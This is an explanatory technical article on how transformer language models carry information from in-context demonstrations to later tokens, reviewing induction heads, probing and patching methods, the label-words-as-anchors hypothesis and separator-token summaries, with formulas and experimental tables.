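# How transformers summarise in-context demonstrations into representations used by later tokens

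## How a transformer carries text forward from one token to later ones

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task that its prompt specifies only by example. The user writes a few worked cases and adds a new input, and the model continues the text with an answer. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so anything the model picks up from the examples has to be in the temporary states it computes while processing the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs, have spent several years tracing those states. Much of the information seems to pass through a few tokens, such as the labels and the punctuation before them, but researchers disagree about what those tokens hold.

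A short prompt is enough to set up the problem:

```
A warm and funny film -> foo
The plot made no sense -> bar
I loved every minute ->
```

The right continuation is foo. Ordinary text doesn't connect foo with praise, so the model has to use the examples in the prompt. The answer depends on the first text being favourable and followed by foo, the second being unfavourable and followed by bar, and the last line being favourable. The model makes its prediction at the final arrow, so all of this information has to reach that position from earlier in the prompt.

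Each worked example is a demonstration, made up of an input text $x_i$, a separator $s_i$ (here the arrow) and a label $y_i$. So $x_1$ is "A warm and funny film", $s_1$ is the arrow after it and $y_1$ is foo. The last line is the query $x_q$, followed by its separator $s_q$. This prompt has only two demonstrations so that it is easier to follow, but real models need more. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested similar prompts on models with three to four billion parameters. The models gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, compared with 96% with six per class.

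### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, and passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers (28 or 36 in the models Gao and Gao used). Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

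$$h_\ell^t = h_0^t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_k^t + m_k^t\right)$$

where $h_0^t$ is the embedding and $a_k^t$ and $m_k^t$ are what the attention module and the MLP of layer $k$ added at that position.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer writes into it stays available to later layers unless something deletes it. The stream can have thousands of dimensions, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different parts of the same vector without interfering with each other.

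In the running example, the vector at $y_1$ starts as the embedding of foo. By the middle of the network, it might also hold information about the film, the arrow, and the token's position in the prompt.

### Attention, keys and values

Each attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query $x_q$; the field uses the word for both.) In the standard form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also set out,

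$$q_t = W_Q h^t, \qquad k_j = W_K h^j, \qquad v_j = W_V h^j$$

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O\sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\,v_j$$

The head compares the query vector at position $t$ with the key at every position up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights $A_{t,j}$ that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream at $t$. The size of the head is $d$. The key at a position determines how much attention it gets, and the value determines what the head copies from it. A token can therefore get a lot of attention even if its value contains nothing useful, or get little attention even if its value is useful.

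Suppose, for example, that a head at $s_q$ gives foo a score of 3, gives bar and the first token of the prompt a score of 1 each, and scores everything else so low that it doesn't count. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, which give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the head writes mostly foo's value into the stream at $s_q$. Since the weights have to sum to one, a head that finds no match must still attend to something, often the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues point out that the values at these tokens tend to be small, so a large attention weight doesn't prove that much information moved.

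The sums stop at $t$, so a token can draw on itself and earlier positions but not on later ones. This causal rule limits what each token's state can contain. The words in $x_1$ and the arrow $s_1$ cannot reflect the label foo, which comes after them. The arrow can gather information from the text of its demonstration, but $y_1$ is the first position that can combine the text with the label. No state in either demonstration can depend on the query, so the model cannot tailor what it stores there to the question.

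The residual stream at $s_q$ starts from the embedding of an arrow, and MLPs work on one position at a time. Information from other positions can therefore reach $s_q$ only through attention, as the keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ in the formula.

Gao and Gao give a short proof of this. They consider two prompts of equal length that differ only at certain positions. They run the model on the first prompt and, in every layer, overwrite the keys and values at those positions with the ones from a run on the second prompt. The remaining positions have the same tokens in both prompts, so at the input they match the second run. If they match going into a layer, they form the same queries and read the same keys and values, so they also match coming out. By induction over the layers, the model gives exactly the answer it would have given to the second prompt. The proof doesn't depend on training, so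 it also holds for a network with random weights.

### The induction head

The best-understood case of a transformer carrying information forward is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models without MLPs. An induction head continues repeated patterns, so if A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

In a sequence A B … A, carrying B forward to the second A takes two attention heads. At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position, so the residual stream at B holds both B's identity and the fact that A preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches keys encoding "preceded by A". It attends to B, whose key comes from the preceding token, and copies B's value, which comes from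 B itself. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the identity of the attended token is "quite irrelevant" to where the head attends.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer model on a task closer to the running example, in which a list of items, each followed by its label, ends with one of the items repeated. In the trained model, each label copies information from the item before it, and the repeated item then attends to the label that holds information about the matching item. One layer could not do this, because the label and the repeated item have no information in common until the label has copied from its item. They proved that, under idealised training conditions, learning can move the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the size of the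 model. In their experiments, three of these directions made up the induction head, and training only those three worked about as well.

A literal induction head would do badly on the film prompt, though. The current token at $s_q$ is an arrow, and earlier arrows came before both foo and bar, so the head would attend to both labels without distinguishing between them. It could help the model answer with one of the labels, but picking the right one requires matching on the kind of text before the arrow.

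Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that match on categories. They wrote lists that labelled a month and an animal 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. At the colon before each label, one head in a 13-billion-parameter model put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. The same head also copied random sequences word for word. They proposed that such heads follow a looser rule, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. They also proposed that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning. Their evidence for this is causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones.

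Several later proposals extend the same idea. Under the anchor hypothesis, each label token gathers information from its whole demonstration, and the final position then reads that information from the label tokens. Gao and Gao describe the heads that read the labels as induction heads that match on a class. Researchers studying task vectors look for a single state at the end of the prompt that represents the task.

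Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour here. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 can also continue repeated patterns by a different route, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. The information carried between tokens is then a position and does not include which token came before. Telling such cases apart requires examining the states themselves.

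### Probing, masking, mean ablation and patching

Experimenters often score the model's answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

Researchers use probing to test what information they can read from a state. They run the model on many prompts, save the vector at one place, such as $s_1$ in a middle layer, and train a simple classifier to predict some property from it, such as whether $x_1$ was favourable. If the classifier does well on new prompts, the vector contains that information. A powerful enough classifier can fit almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing its accuracy with that on a control task with random labels. If foo means favourable in every prompt, a probe on $y_1$ can predict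 the class just by detecting foo, so researchers have to vary which label goes with which class across prompts.

Even a clean probe result doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how models plan rhymes, encounters this problem at line breaks. If a newline token attends strongly to the rhyme word before it, its state will encode the rhyme whether or not any later token reads it from there. The same applies to an arrow token that attends to a film review. One response is to delete the direction the probe found and see whether the model performs worse. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that deleting a single direction does not test necessity, since the information may still be there in another form. It recommends training a new probe on the altered states before drawing conclusions.

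Masking stops some tokens from attending to others by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. If accuracy drops sharply when no later token can attend to $y_1$, then the model needed something that later tokens got from $y_1$. But the mask removes several things at once: the identity of foo, anything $y_1$ had gathered about the film, the cue that a label follows an arrow, and whatever $y_1$'s position in the prompt conveyed. Losing any of these could explain the drop.

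Masking also changes the remaining weights, because they must still sum to one. In the arithmetic above, removing foo would raise the weights on bar and the first token from 0.11 to 0.5 each. And if a mask only stops $s_q$ from attending to $y_1$, information from $y_1$ can still reach $s_q$ through $y_2$.

Mean ablation replaces a state, or the output of a head, with its average over many prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and loses most of what varies between them. If the prompts all use the arrow format but differ in their texts, the averaged state at $y_1$ still reflects the template and the position, but has lost most of what was particular to its film. If foo comes first in every prompt, the average keeps foo too. Mean ablation is therefore more selective than masking, but what it removes depends entirely on the set of prompts. A small effect is also hard to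 interpret. Olsson and colleagues caution that removing a head measures only its marginal contribution, and that two heads with similar functions can each look unimportant.

Patching replaces a state with the corresponding state from a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one vector taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards Paris, that vector carried enough information to shift the answer in that setting.

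Patching is useful here because the experimenter chooses how the two prompts differ. For example, we can change only $x_1$ in the film prompt, to "A cold and tedious film", and keep foo as its label. We then save the keys and values at $y_1$ from this version and insert them into the original run. The label, arrows and positions are identical in the two prompts, so a change in the margin can only come from what those keys and values carry about $x_1$. Unlike masking, a second comparison that replaces the original $x_1$ with a different favourable text can show whether the effect comes from the class or the wording.

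Patching can still mislead. Gao and Gao exchanged foo and bar throughout their prompts and then patched the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer. The answer flipped by exactly the full amount, but their own proof shows that it had to, so even an untrained network would pass the test. Only partial patches are informative, such as patching keys without values or patching a limited band of layers.

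A failed patch is also weak evidence that a position never carried the information, because information moves between tokens across layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched between sentences about a linguist and an actor, and found that the position where a patch worked shifted from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones. If a late patch at $y_1$ does nothing, the final arrow may already have received the relevant information in an earlier layer.

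Patching one state at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two states change together. If $s_1$ and $y_1$ both held the class of the text and later tokens needed only one of them, patching either alone might leave the answer unchanged. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this method can miss in an idealised case, where the output is a cubic polynomial of the patched states and the connections between them are affine (linear plus a constant). With two states, 30% of the dimensions of that class of functions are undetectable by patching one state at a time, and with five, 71.4% are. These shares match the fraction of polynomial terms that multiply different states together, which is 3 of 10 with two states and 40 of 56 with five.

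### Content, template or position

A carrier token is any token whose state might hold information about a demonstration for later tokens to use. In the film prompt, the obvious candidates are the arrows and the labels, which might be carrying any of three things.

One possibility is that the state at $s_1$ or $y_1$ reflects the demonstration's content, such as the fact that *this* text was favourable, or perhaps more detail. If so, replacing the description of the warm and funny film with one of a cold and tedious film should change the state, and patching in the changed state should shift the answer.

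Or the token might only mark the template. Its state would record an arrow followed by a label, whatever the film was like. That would still help the model by showing where the labels are and that the answer should be one of them, and it is all a literal induction head would need. If the token works this way, swapping the film would not affect performance, but replacing the arrows with irregular punctuation would hurt it.

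The state could also record position, either by marking foo as part of the first demonstration and bar as part of the second, or by tracking how far each is from the end. A model could use this to keep texts paired with their labels or to give more weight to recent examples. Reordering the demonstrations would then change the states, even if every text kept its label.

The residual stream at $y_1$ has room for all three of these, and a probe may well find them all there, even if the final arrow uses only one.

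## Label words as the place where each demonstration is gathered

The idea that label tokens carry the content of their demonstrations comes from *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, EMNLP 2023). The paper hypothesises that in shallow layers, the ones nearest the input, each label token gathers information from the words before it, and that in deep layers, the final position extracts this information from the label tokens to make the prediction. The paper calls the label tokens anchors.

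In the film prompt, the early layers would record in the state at foo that the preceding text was favourable, and in the state at bar that the preceding text was unfavourable. The late layers at the final arrow would then compare the query with both states and output foo.

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and repeated the main tests on GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They used four classification datasets: SST-2 (film reviews, positive or negative), TREC (questions of six types), AGNews (news articles on four topics) and EmoC (dialogues with four emotion labels). Each prompt had one demonstration per class, in random order. They averaged their results over five random seeds with 1,000 test inputs.

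The labels were ordinary words such as Positive and Negative. This makes several of the results harder to interpret, because a model can connect a cheerful review with the word Positive without learning anything from the prompt.

### Estimating which links matter

Wang and colleagues started by scoring every attention link in the network. For the link from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $\ell$, the saliency score is

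$$I_\ell(i,j)=\sum_h\left|A_{h,\ell}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}(i,j)}\right|$$

where $A_{h,\ell}(i,j)$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, minus the log-probability of the correct label. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. Multiplying it by the weight gives an estimate of what would happen if the link disappeared. If a head at $s_q$ gives foo a weight of 0.79 and the gradient is −0.5, removing the link should raise the loss by about 0.4 nats. An attention sink with a large weight but a nearly empty value would score close to zero, so saliency is a better guide than the attention weights alone.

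They then averaged the scores over three groups of links. With the labels at positions $p_1,\dots,p_C$ and the final position at $q$,

$$S_{wp}=\underset{k,\;j<p_k}{\text{mean}}\;I_\ell(p_k,j),\qquad S_{pq}=\underset{k}{\text{mean}}\;I_\ell(q,p_k)$$

and $S_{ww}$ is the mean over all the other links. So $S_{wp}$ measures the flow from earlier words into the labels, $S_{pq}$ the flow from the labels to the final position, and $S_{ww}$ everything else.

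In the early layers of GPT2-XL, $S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ low. $S_{wp}$ fell with depth, while $S_{pq}$ rose until it was by far the largest of the three. Both were usually above $S_{ww}$. Prompts with two demonstrations per class gave much the same curves.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but part of it would appear in any transformer. In the last layer, only information that reaches $s_q$ can affect the answer, because no later layer uses the other positions. $S_{wp}$ is therefore zero there, even in an untrained network. Almost all the links in $S_{ww}$ are zero there too. A prompt of 100 tokens has 4,950 links between different positions, and only 99 of them end at the final one. A high $S_{pq}$ and a low $S_{ww}$ in deep layers are thus weak evidence that labels are special. A better test is to compare $S_{pq}$ with the links into $s_q$ from tokens that aren't labels.

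Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) make that comparison for another model, LLaMA-7B, in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning*. They used a nearly identical measure to score every pair of positions in layer 14, a middle layer. The links from the demonstrations' answers to the final separator scored highest on both tasks, naming capital cities and sorting strings by length.

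Saliency is estimated from a gradient, so it is accurate for small changes in a weight but may be less accurate for deleting a link, which can be a large change. Because saliency is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether a link made the model's prediction better or worse.

### Cutting the labels off from the text before them

To test the first half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues zeroed every attention weight from a label token to earlier positions, in either the first five layers or the last five. In those layers, the label could receive nothing from the text before it.

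They compared the outputs with the intact model's, using two measures. Label loyalty is the share of inputs on which the model still chose the same label. Word loyalty is the number of words shared by the lists of the five most probable next words before and after the intervention, divided by the number of distinct words across both lists.

| Model | Layers isolated | Label loyalty (%) | Word loyalty (%) |
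|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | First 5 | 44.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT2-XL | Last 5 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| GPT-J | First 5 | 62.1 | 53.8 |
| GPT-J | Last 5 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

Choosing labels uniformly at random would give a label loyalty of about 29% across the four datasets, so isolation in the early layers brought GPT2-XL most of the way down to chance. Isolating more of the early layers disrupted its predictions further, while isolating more of the late layers had less effect.

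The late-layer result again follows partly from the architecture. No other token can read what a label token receives in the last layer, so isolating label tokens there cannot change the answer. The early-layer result is more informative, and it shows that label tokens need to receive something from earlier positions.

The intervention doesn't establish that label words need the content of the demonstration, because along with the review it removes the word "Sentiment" and the colon before the label, any earlier labels, and the attention sink at the start of the prompt. GPT2-XL's word loyalty of 6.3% suggests that more than content was lost. Two lists of five words that share only one score 11%, so at 6.3% the lists typically had no word in common. If the model had lost only the information about which review was favourable, it would presumably still rank Positive and Negative near the top,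 so it seems to have lost the format of the task too.

The depth at which label words gather each demonstration is also uncertain. The main comparison covers only the first and last five layers of GPT2-XL, leaving out the 38 in between. Gao and Gao later found that, in newer models, heads in the middle layers write the class of the text into the label token. If GPT2-XL works the same way, isolating the label words in its first five layers mostly disrupted some earlier step.

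Wang and colleagues ran one version of the test on SST-2 with A and B in place of Positive and Negative, so that the meaning of the labels could not help. GPT2-XL and GPT-J do little better than chance with such labels, so the researchers used LLaMA-33B with eight demonstrations per class, which reached 83.0% accuracy. As a control, they isolated randomly chosen words instead of labels. Isolating the labels in the first five layers had a larger effect than either isolating random words in those layers or isolating the labels in the last five. At least in this model, general damage from cutting early attention therefore can't explain the whole result.

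### Attention to a label and the choice of that label

The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is a correlation. In each layer, Wang and colleagues summed the attention from the final position to each label token across all heads. They then treated these sums as classifier scores and measured how well they predicted the label the model chose, whether or not it was correct.

They measured this with AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that attention to the token Positive is higher on an input where the model answered Positive than on one where it didn't. Chance is 0.5, and the score reached about 0.8 in the deep layers of both models.

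To see where along the network the relation builds up, they accumulated the excess over chance:

$$R_\ell=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}(\text{AUCROC}_i-0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\text{AUCROC}_i-0.5)}$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. $R_\ell$ stayed near zero through the first few layers and rose mainly in the middle and late ones. They concluded that the model makes its classification decision mostly in deep layers, by extracting information from the labels.

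The correlation between attention to a label word and the model's answer could come from the identity of the label alone. GPT2-XL might recognise from its general knowledge of English that the query is a favourable review, and an attention head in a late layer might then attend to the word Positive because the model is about to produce it. Attention would then predict the answer very well even if the state at Positive held no information about the review before it. This is plausible for familiar tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones barely hurts performance, so in that setting the model can't be relying much on which text came before which label.

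The test with A and B is relevant to this objection because LLaMA-33B had to learn from the prompt which letter meant favourable. Attention to the labels again correlated most strongly with the answer in deep layers. But this correlation doesn't rule out that the model could have chosen A in some other way and attended to the earlier A afterwards.

### Re-weighting the anchors

Wang and colleagues also used the hypothesis to build three applications, which they offered as further support for it. The first starts from the attention formula. When two labels compete within one head, the softmax denominators cancel, leaving

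$$\log\frac{A(q,p_i)}{A(q,p_C)}=\frac{q_q\cdot(k_{p_i}-k_{p_C})}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $q_q$ is the query vector at the final position and $k_{p_i}$ is the key at label $i$. The expression has the form of logistic regression, a standard classifier that multiplies an input's features by a set of weights. In this case, the features are the query vector and the weights are the label keys. The analogy leaves out the value vectors because it treats attention as if it were the head's output.

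Logistic regression normally has an intercept for each class as well, and the formula has none. Wang and colleagues added one. For each class in each head, they learned a number $\beta$ and multiplied the attention to that label by $e^{\beta}$. They left the model's own weights alone and trained only these numbers, on four extra labelled examples per class. Limited computing power kept them to GPT2-XL. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

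| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.3 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 15.4 | 51.9 |
| Five demonstrations per class | 64.8 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 46.9 |
| One per class, anchors re-weighted | 90.1 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 41.6 | 68.6 |

The second row shows results with the extra examples in the prompt instead (AGNews had room for only three per class), which lowered average accuracy. Re-weighting raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points over the one-demonstration prompt and added little overhead when the model runs.

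Most of that gain comes from SST-2 and EmoC, where accuracy rose by 29 and 26 points, compared with 3 on TREC. GPT2-XL started at 15.4% on EmoC, below the 25% expected from guessing uniformly among four labels, so it probably had a strong preference for the wrong labels. An intercept can correct this because it raises or lowers a label by the same factor for every query. Wang and colleagues note that a model's preferences for particular label words distort its output probabilities. Re-weighting could therefore help even if each label token encoded only which label it was.

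Other ways of training on a handful of examples also help GPT2-XL a great deal. *GNNavi* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2024) compared several, using one demonstration per class in the prompt and five training examples per class. On the same four datasets, the untrained model averaged 47.2%. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to each layer, raised the average to 75.7%, and adapters, which are small trainable modules, raised it to 79.2%. Neither method gives label tokens a special role. The paper's own method, based on the anchor hypothesis, adds a layer that passes information from earlier words to the labels and from the labels to the final token. It averaged 79.9%, only 0.7 points more than adapters.

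These methods train millions of parameters, and Yuan and colleagues used a further 1,000 labelled examples to pick the best version of each, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from re-weighting. Still, a large gain from a little training is easy to get in this model and is weak evidence about what its label tokens contain.

### Similar keys and confused classes

Under the logistic regression analogy, the model should tend to confuse two classes if their labels have similar keys, because the final position will then give both labels similar attention whatever the query is.

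Wang and colleagues checked this on the 500 test questions of TREC, using GPT2-XL. For each head, they found the ten directions along which the query vectors varied most, projected the label keys onto them, and joined the results into one vector $\hat k$ per label. The predicted separation of two classes was the distance between their vectors, divided by the largest distance between any pair:

$$\text{Confusion}^{\text{pred}}_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\hat k_{p_i}-\hat k_{p_j}\rVert}{\max_{s\neq t}\lVert\hat k_{p_s}-\hat k_{p_t}\rVert}$$

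Despite the name, a low value means more confusion. They measured the actual confusion by how well the model's probabilities separated the two classes on questions that belonged to either one, again as an AUC-ROC.

The keys correctly identified Description/Entity as the worst pair and did reasonably well on Entity/Abbreviation and Description/Abbreviation. Results were similar for numbers of directions from 5 to 200.

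This connects errors to the keys at the label tokens, which is closer to the mechanism than a count of attention weights. But each prompt had only one demonstration per class, so the keys at Description and Entity differed in label word, example question and position all at once. Any of these could have brought the two keys close together. For example, the words "description" and "entity" might have similar representations in GPT2-XL.

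### What survives when the demonstrations are compressed

The remaining application comes closest to showing that content is stored. Since a demonstration's states can't depend on the query, a model can compute them once and reuse them. Wang and colleagues ran the full demonstrations through the model, saved the states of a few tokens at every layer, and discarded the rest. They then placed the saved states before each new query.

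They first tried keeping only the states of the label tokens, but the model could not do the task. They suspected that it also needed the formatting to recognise what kind of answer to give, so the version they evaluated kept the states of the formatting tokens too, such as "Review", "Sentiment" and the colons.

They compared this with two alternatives of the same length. One gave the model the labels and formatting as plain text, so that it had never processed the example reviews at all. The other kept saved states from randomly chosen positions. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four datasets:

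| Model | What the query could use | Label loyalty | Word loyalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Full demonstrations | 100 | 100 | 51.9 |
| GPT2-XL | Labels and formatting, plain text | 51.1 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Random saved states | 44.3 | 6.6 | 31.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Labels and formatting, saved states | 79.5 | 62.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-J | Full demonstrations | 100 | 100 | 56.8 |
| GPT-J | Labels and formatting, plain text | 53.5 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
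| GPT-J | Random saved states | 47.8 | 1.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-J | Labels and formatting, saved states | 89.1 | 75.0 | 55.6 |

Compression made the models about 1.8 times faster overall, with larger speedups for longer demonstrations. GPT2-XL ran 1.1 times faster on SST-2, where the demonstrations totalled 18 tokens, and 2.5 times faster on AGNews, where they totalled 151. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points in GPT-J and by a more serious 6.9 points in GPT2-XL.

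The saved states scored higher than the plain text, by 6 points in GPT2-XL and 15 in GPT-J. Both contain the same labels in the same format, but only the saved states come from a run in which the model processed the reviews. The simplest explanation is that some information about the reviews had moved into the labels and the formatting tokens. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the saved states also kept traces of their original positions, and a list of labels with no reviews is an unusual prompt.

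The experiment doesn't show which of the kept tokens held the information. The colon before "Positive" comes after the whole review, so it could have gathered the review's content as well as the label could. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for keeping only the labels.

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) let the model process four demonstrations normally, then limited which demonstration tokens the query could attend to. The labels and a short task instruction always stayed visible. Over six datasets, Llama 2 7B averaged 70.7% accuracy with everything visible and 67.3% with only the labels and the template. Accuracy fell to 37.9% when the query could attend to the labels and content words but not the template, function words or punctuation, compared with 36.0% with no demonstrations.

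So the label states, and any information they had gathered, were almost useless to this model without the surrounding tokens. On AGNews, accuracy was 0.9%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering with one of the four topics. This fits the suspicion that formatting tokens tell the model what kind of answer to give, although Bai and colleagues argue that these tokens also gather content and serve as anchors themselves.

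Label states may still hold information even if the model fails without the template, and patching them while leaving the template in place is a fairer test. Zheng and colleagues did this in LLaMA-7B, which had to learn from the prompt to answer 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. They copied the answer-position states from a normal prompt into one with unrelated strings and random answers. On strings made only of the letters a and b, accuracy reached 66%, compared with 78% for intact demonstrations and 50% for guessing. The random answers next to unrelated strings could not have conveyed the rule, so the copied states must have carried something about the original strings.

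## Separator tokens: do they hold the example's content or only mark the template?

In the film prompt, the arrow after "A warm and funny film" is the first token that can attend to the whole text. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) propose that language models use this position to summarise each example. In their account, the model first encodes the text in the state at the separator, which they call the forerunner token. The label token then copies this encoding and merges it with its own meaning. Finally, the model finds labels whose examples resemble the query and copies from them into the query's state.

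On this view, foo gets its information about the film indirectly, through the arrow. The anchor hypothesis doesn't include a special role for the separator. A more modest possibility is that the arrow only signals to later tokens that a label comes next.

### How well a separator represents its text

Cho and colleagues studied Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion) on six sentence classification datasets, usually with four demonstrations. In their prompt templates, such as "sentence: … sentiment: positive", the separator was the colon before the label. Most of the detailed results come from the larger Llama model, which has 80 layers.

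They wanted to know whether the state at the colon represents the text in general, without choosing a property to look for. For this they needed a reference, and they used BGE M3, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. If two texts have similar BGE vectors, a good representation at the colon should also make them similar. Kernel alignment measures how often this happens. For each of $n$ texts, it compares the $K$ nearest neighbours in the two sets of vectors:

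$$\text{KA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{state}}(i)\cap N_{\text{BGE}}(i)|}{K}$$

Here $N_{\text{state}}(i)$ is the set of 64 texts whose states have the highest cosine similarity to that of text $i$, and $N_{\text{BGE}}(i)$ is the same for the BGE vectors. With 512 texts, two unrelated representations would share 64/512 = 0.125 of their neighbours by chance, on average.

Alignment at the colon rose over roughly the first 28 layers of Llama 3 70B and stayed high to the end. The label tokens scored lower, even though the measure favours them. Before the first layer, every colon has the same vector, but the labels already fall into two groups, one for "positive" and one for "negative". BGE also tends to group reviews by sentiment, so the labels can align with it above chance without taking in any information from the review text. With two classes of 256 texts each, two representations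 that each pick 64 neighbours at random from the right class will share a quarter of them on average, which is twice the chance level. Cho and colleagues put the expected excess over chance at $0.125(|\mathbb{Y}|-1)$ for $|\mathbb{Y}|$ classes when BGE separates the classes perfectly.

The paper presents the low scores at labels as a correction to the anchor hypothesis, but the correction is limited because BGE vectors reflect a text's topic and wording as well as its sentiment. A label token could hold the one property the task needs and still score badly because it lacks the others.

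The other measure, the centroid classifier, looks for that property directly. It averages the states of 256 training examples by class and assigns each new state to the nearest average:

$$\bar h_y=\underset{i:\,y_i=y}{\text{mean}}\;h_i,\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_y\lVert h-\bar h_y\rVert$$

With two classes, the boundary is the plane halfway between the two averages. A probe this simple can fit little noise, so high accuracy means the classes lie in clearly different regions. At the colon, accuracy was high and rose over about the same layers as the alignment. Cho and colleagues left label tokens out of this test because they contain the answer.

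In Llama 3 70B, the classifier reached 84.3% accuracy on states from layer 34, compared with 66.2% for the full model's answers. The class was therefore available at the final colon for many queries that the model got wrong. However, the comparison favours the classifier because it had 256 labelled examples, while the model had four.

We should also expect the state at every separator to contain information about the class, whether or not later tokens use it. A language model predicts the next token at each position, and the token after $s_2$ is a label. Because of the causal rule, the state at $s_2$ is the same whether $y_2$ follows it or the prompt stops there. Cho and colleagues point out that a prompt with $k$ demonstrations contains a prompt with $k-1$ demonstrations, whose query is the $k$th text. A model that can do the task will therefore work out something about the answer at each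 separator. The probe results at $s_i$ are equally consistent with a summary meant for later tokens and a prediction that no later token uses.

### From the separator to the label

To test whether the encoding moves from the colon to the label, as the merging step requires, Cho and colleagues compared the state at the colon in one layer with the state at the label in the next. They replaced the usual labels with A, B, C and so on to reduce the initial alignment between the two states. The alignment rose gradually across layers, then jumped once the encoding at the colon had stopped improving.

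They also counted the attention heads that could do the copying, defined as those where the attention weight from the label to the colon was at least $5/n_t$, where $n_t$ is the number of tokens before the label. This threshold is five times the weight each token would get if attention were uniform, or 5% when 100 tokens precede the label. The number of such heads peaked in the same layers as the jump in alignment. It hardly changed when they replaced the correct label with a wrong one, so this attention pattern evidently doesn't depend on whether the label matches the text.

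These heads also don't treat labels specially. On SST-2, Cho and colleagues measured how strongly each token in the prompt attended to the one just before it, scaled by context length. They found no notable difference between label tokens and other tokens in any of the four models. The earlier head in an induction circuit behaves the same way. This suggests that a label receives the separator's state only because the separator comes just before it.

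On two sets of film reviews, a centroid classifier trained on states at the colon also recovered the class of the text well from states at the label. It worked with both correct and wrong labels, although better with correct ones, and its accuracy fell after layer 35. Since the classifier was trained only on colons, it could not simply have learned to recognise the words "positive" and "negative". The label state therefore contains information about the text in a form similar to the one at the colon.

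If the arrow and the label foo both attend to "warm" and "funny" through the same heads, their states would resemble each other. A classifier trained on one would then work on the other even if foo never attended to the arrow, so its success doesn't show that foo copied the content from the arrow. Testing that requires intervening on the attention links between them.

### Cutting one link at a time

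Cho and colleagues set the attention weights on one type of link to zero in the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of the layers of Llama 3 8B, which reached 68.55% accuracy with four demonstrations. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives the change when they cut the same number of randomly chosen links in every layer.

| Links cut | First 25% of layers | First 50% | First 75% | All layers | Random links, all layers |
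|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each demonstration's text to its separator | −4.98 | −15.82 | −23.43 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to final separator | −13.87 | −21.10 | −24.74 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
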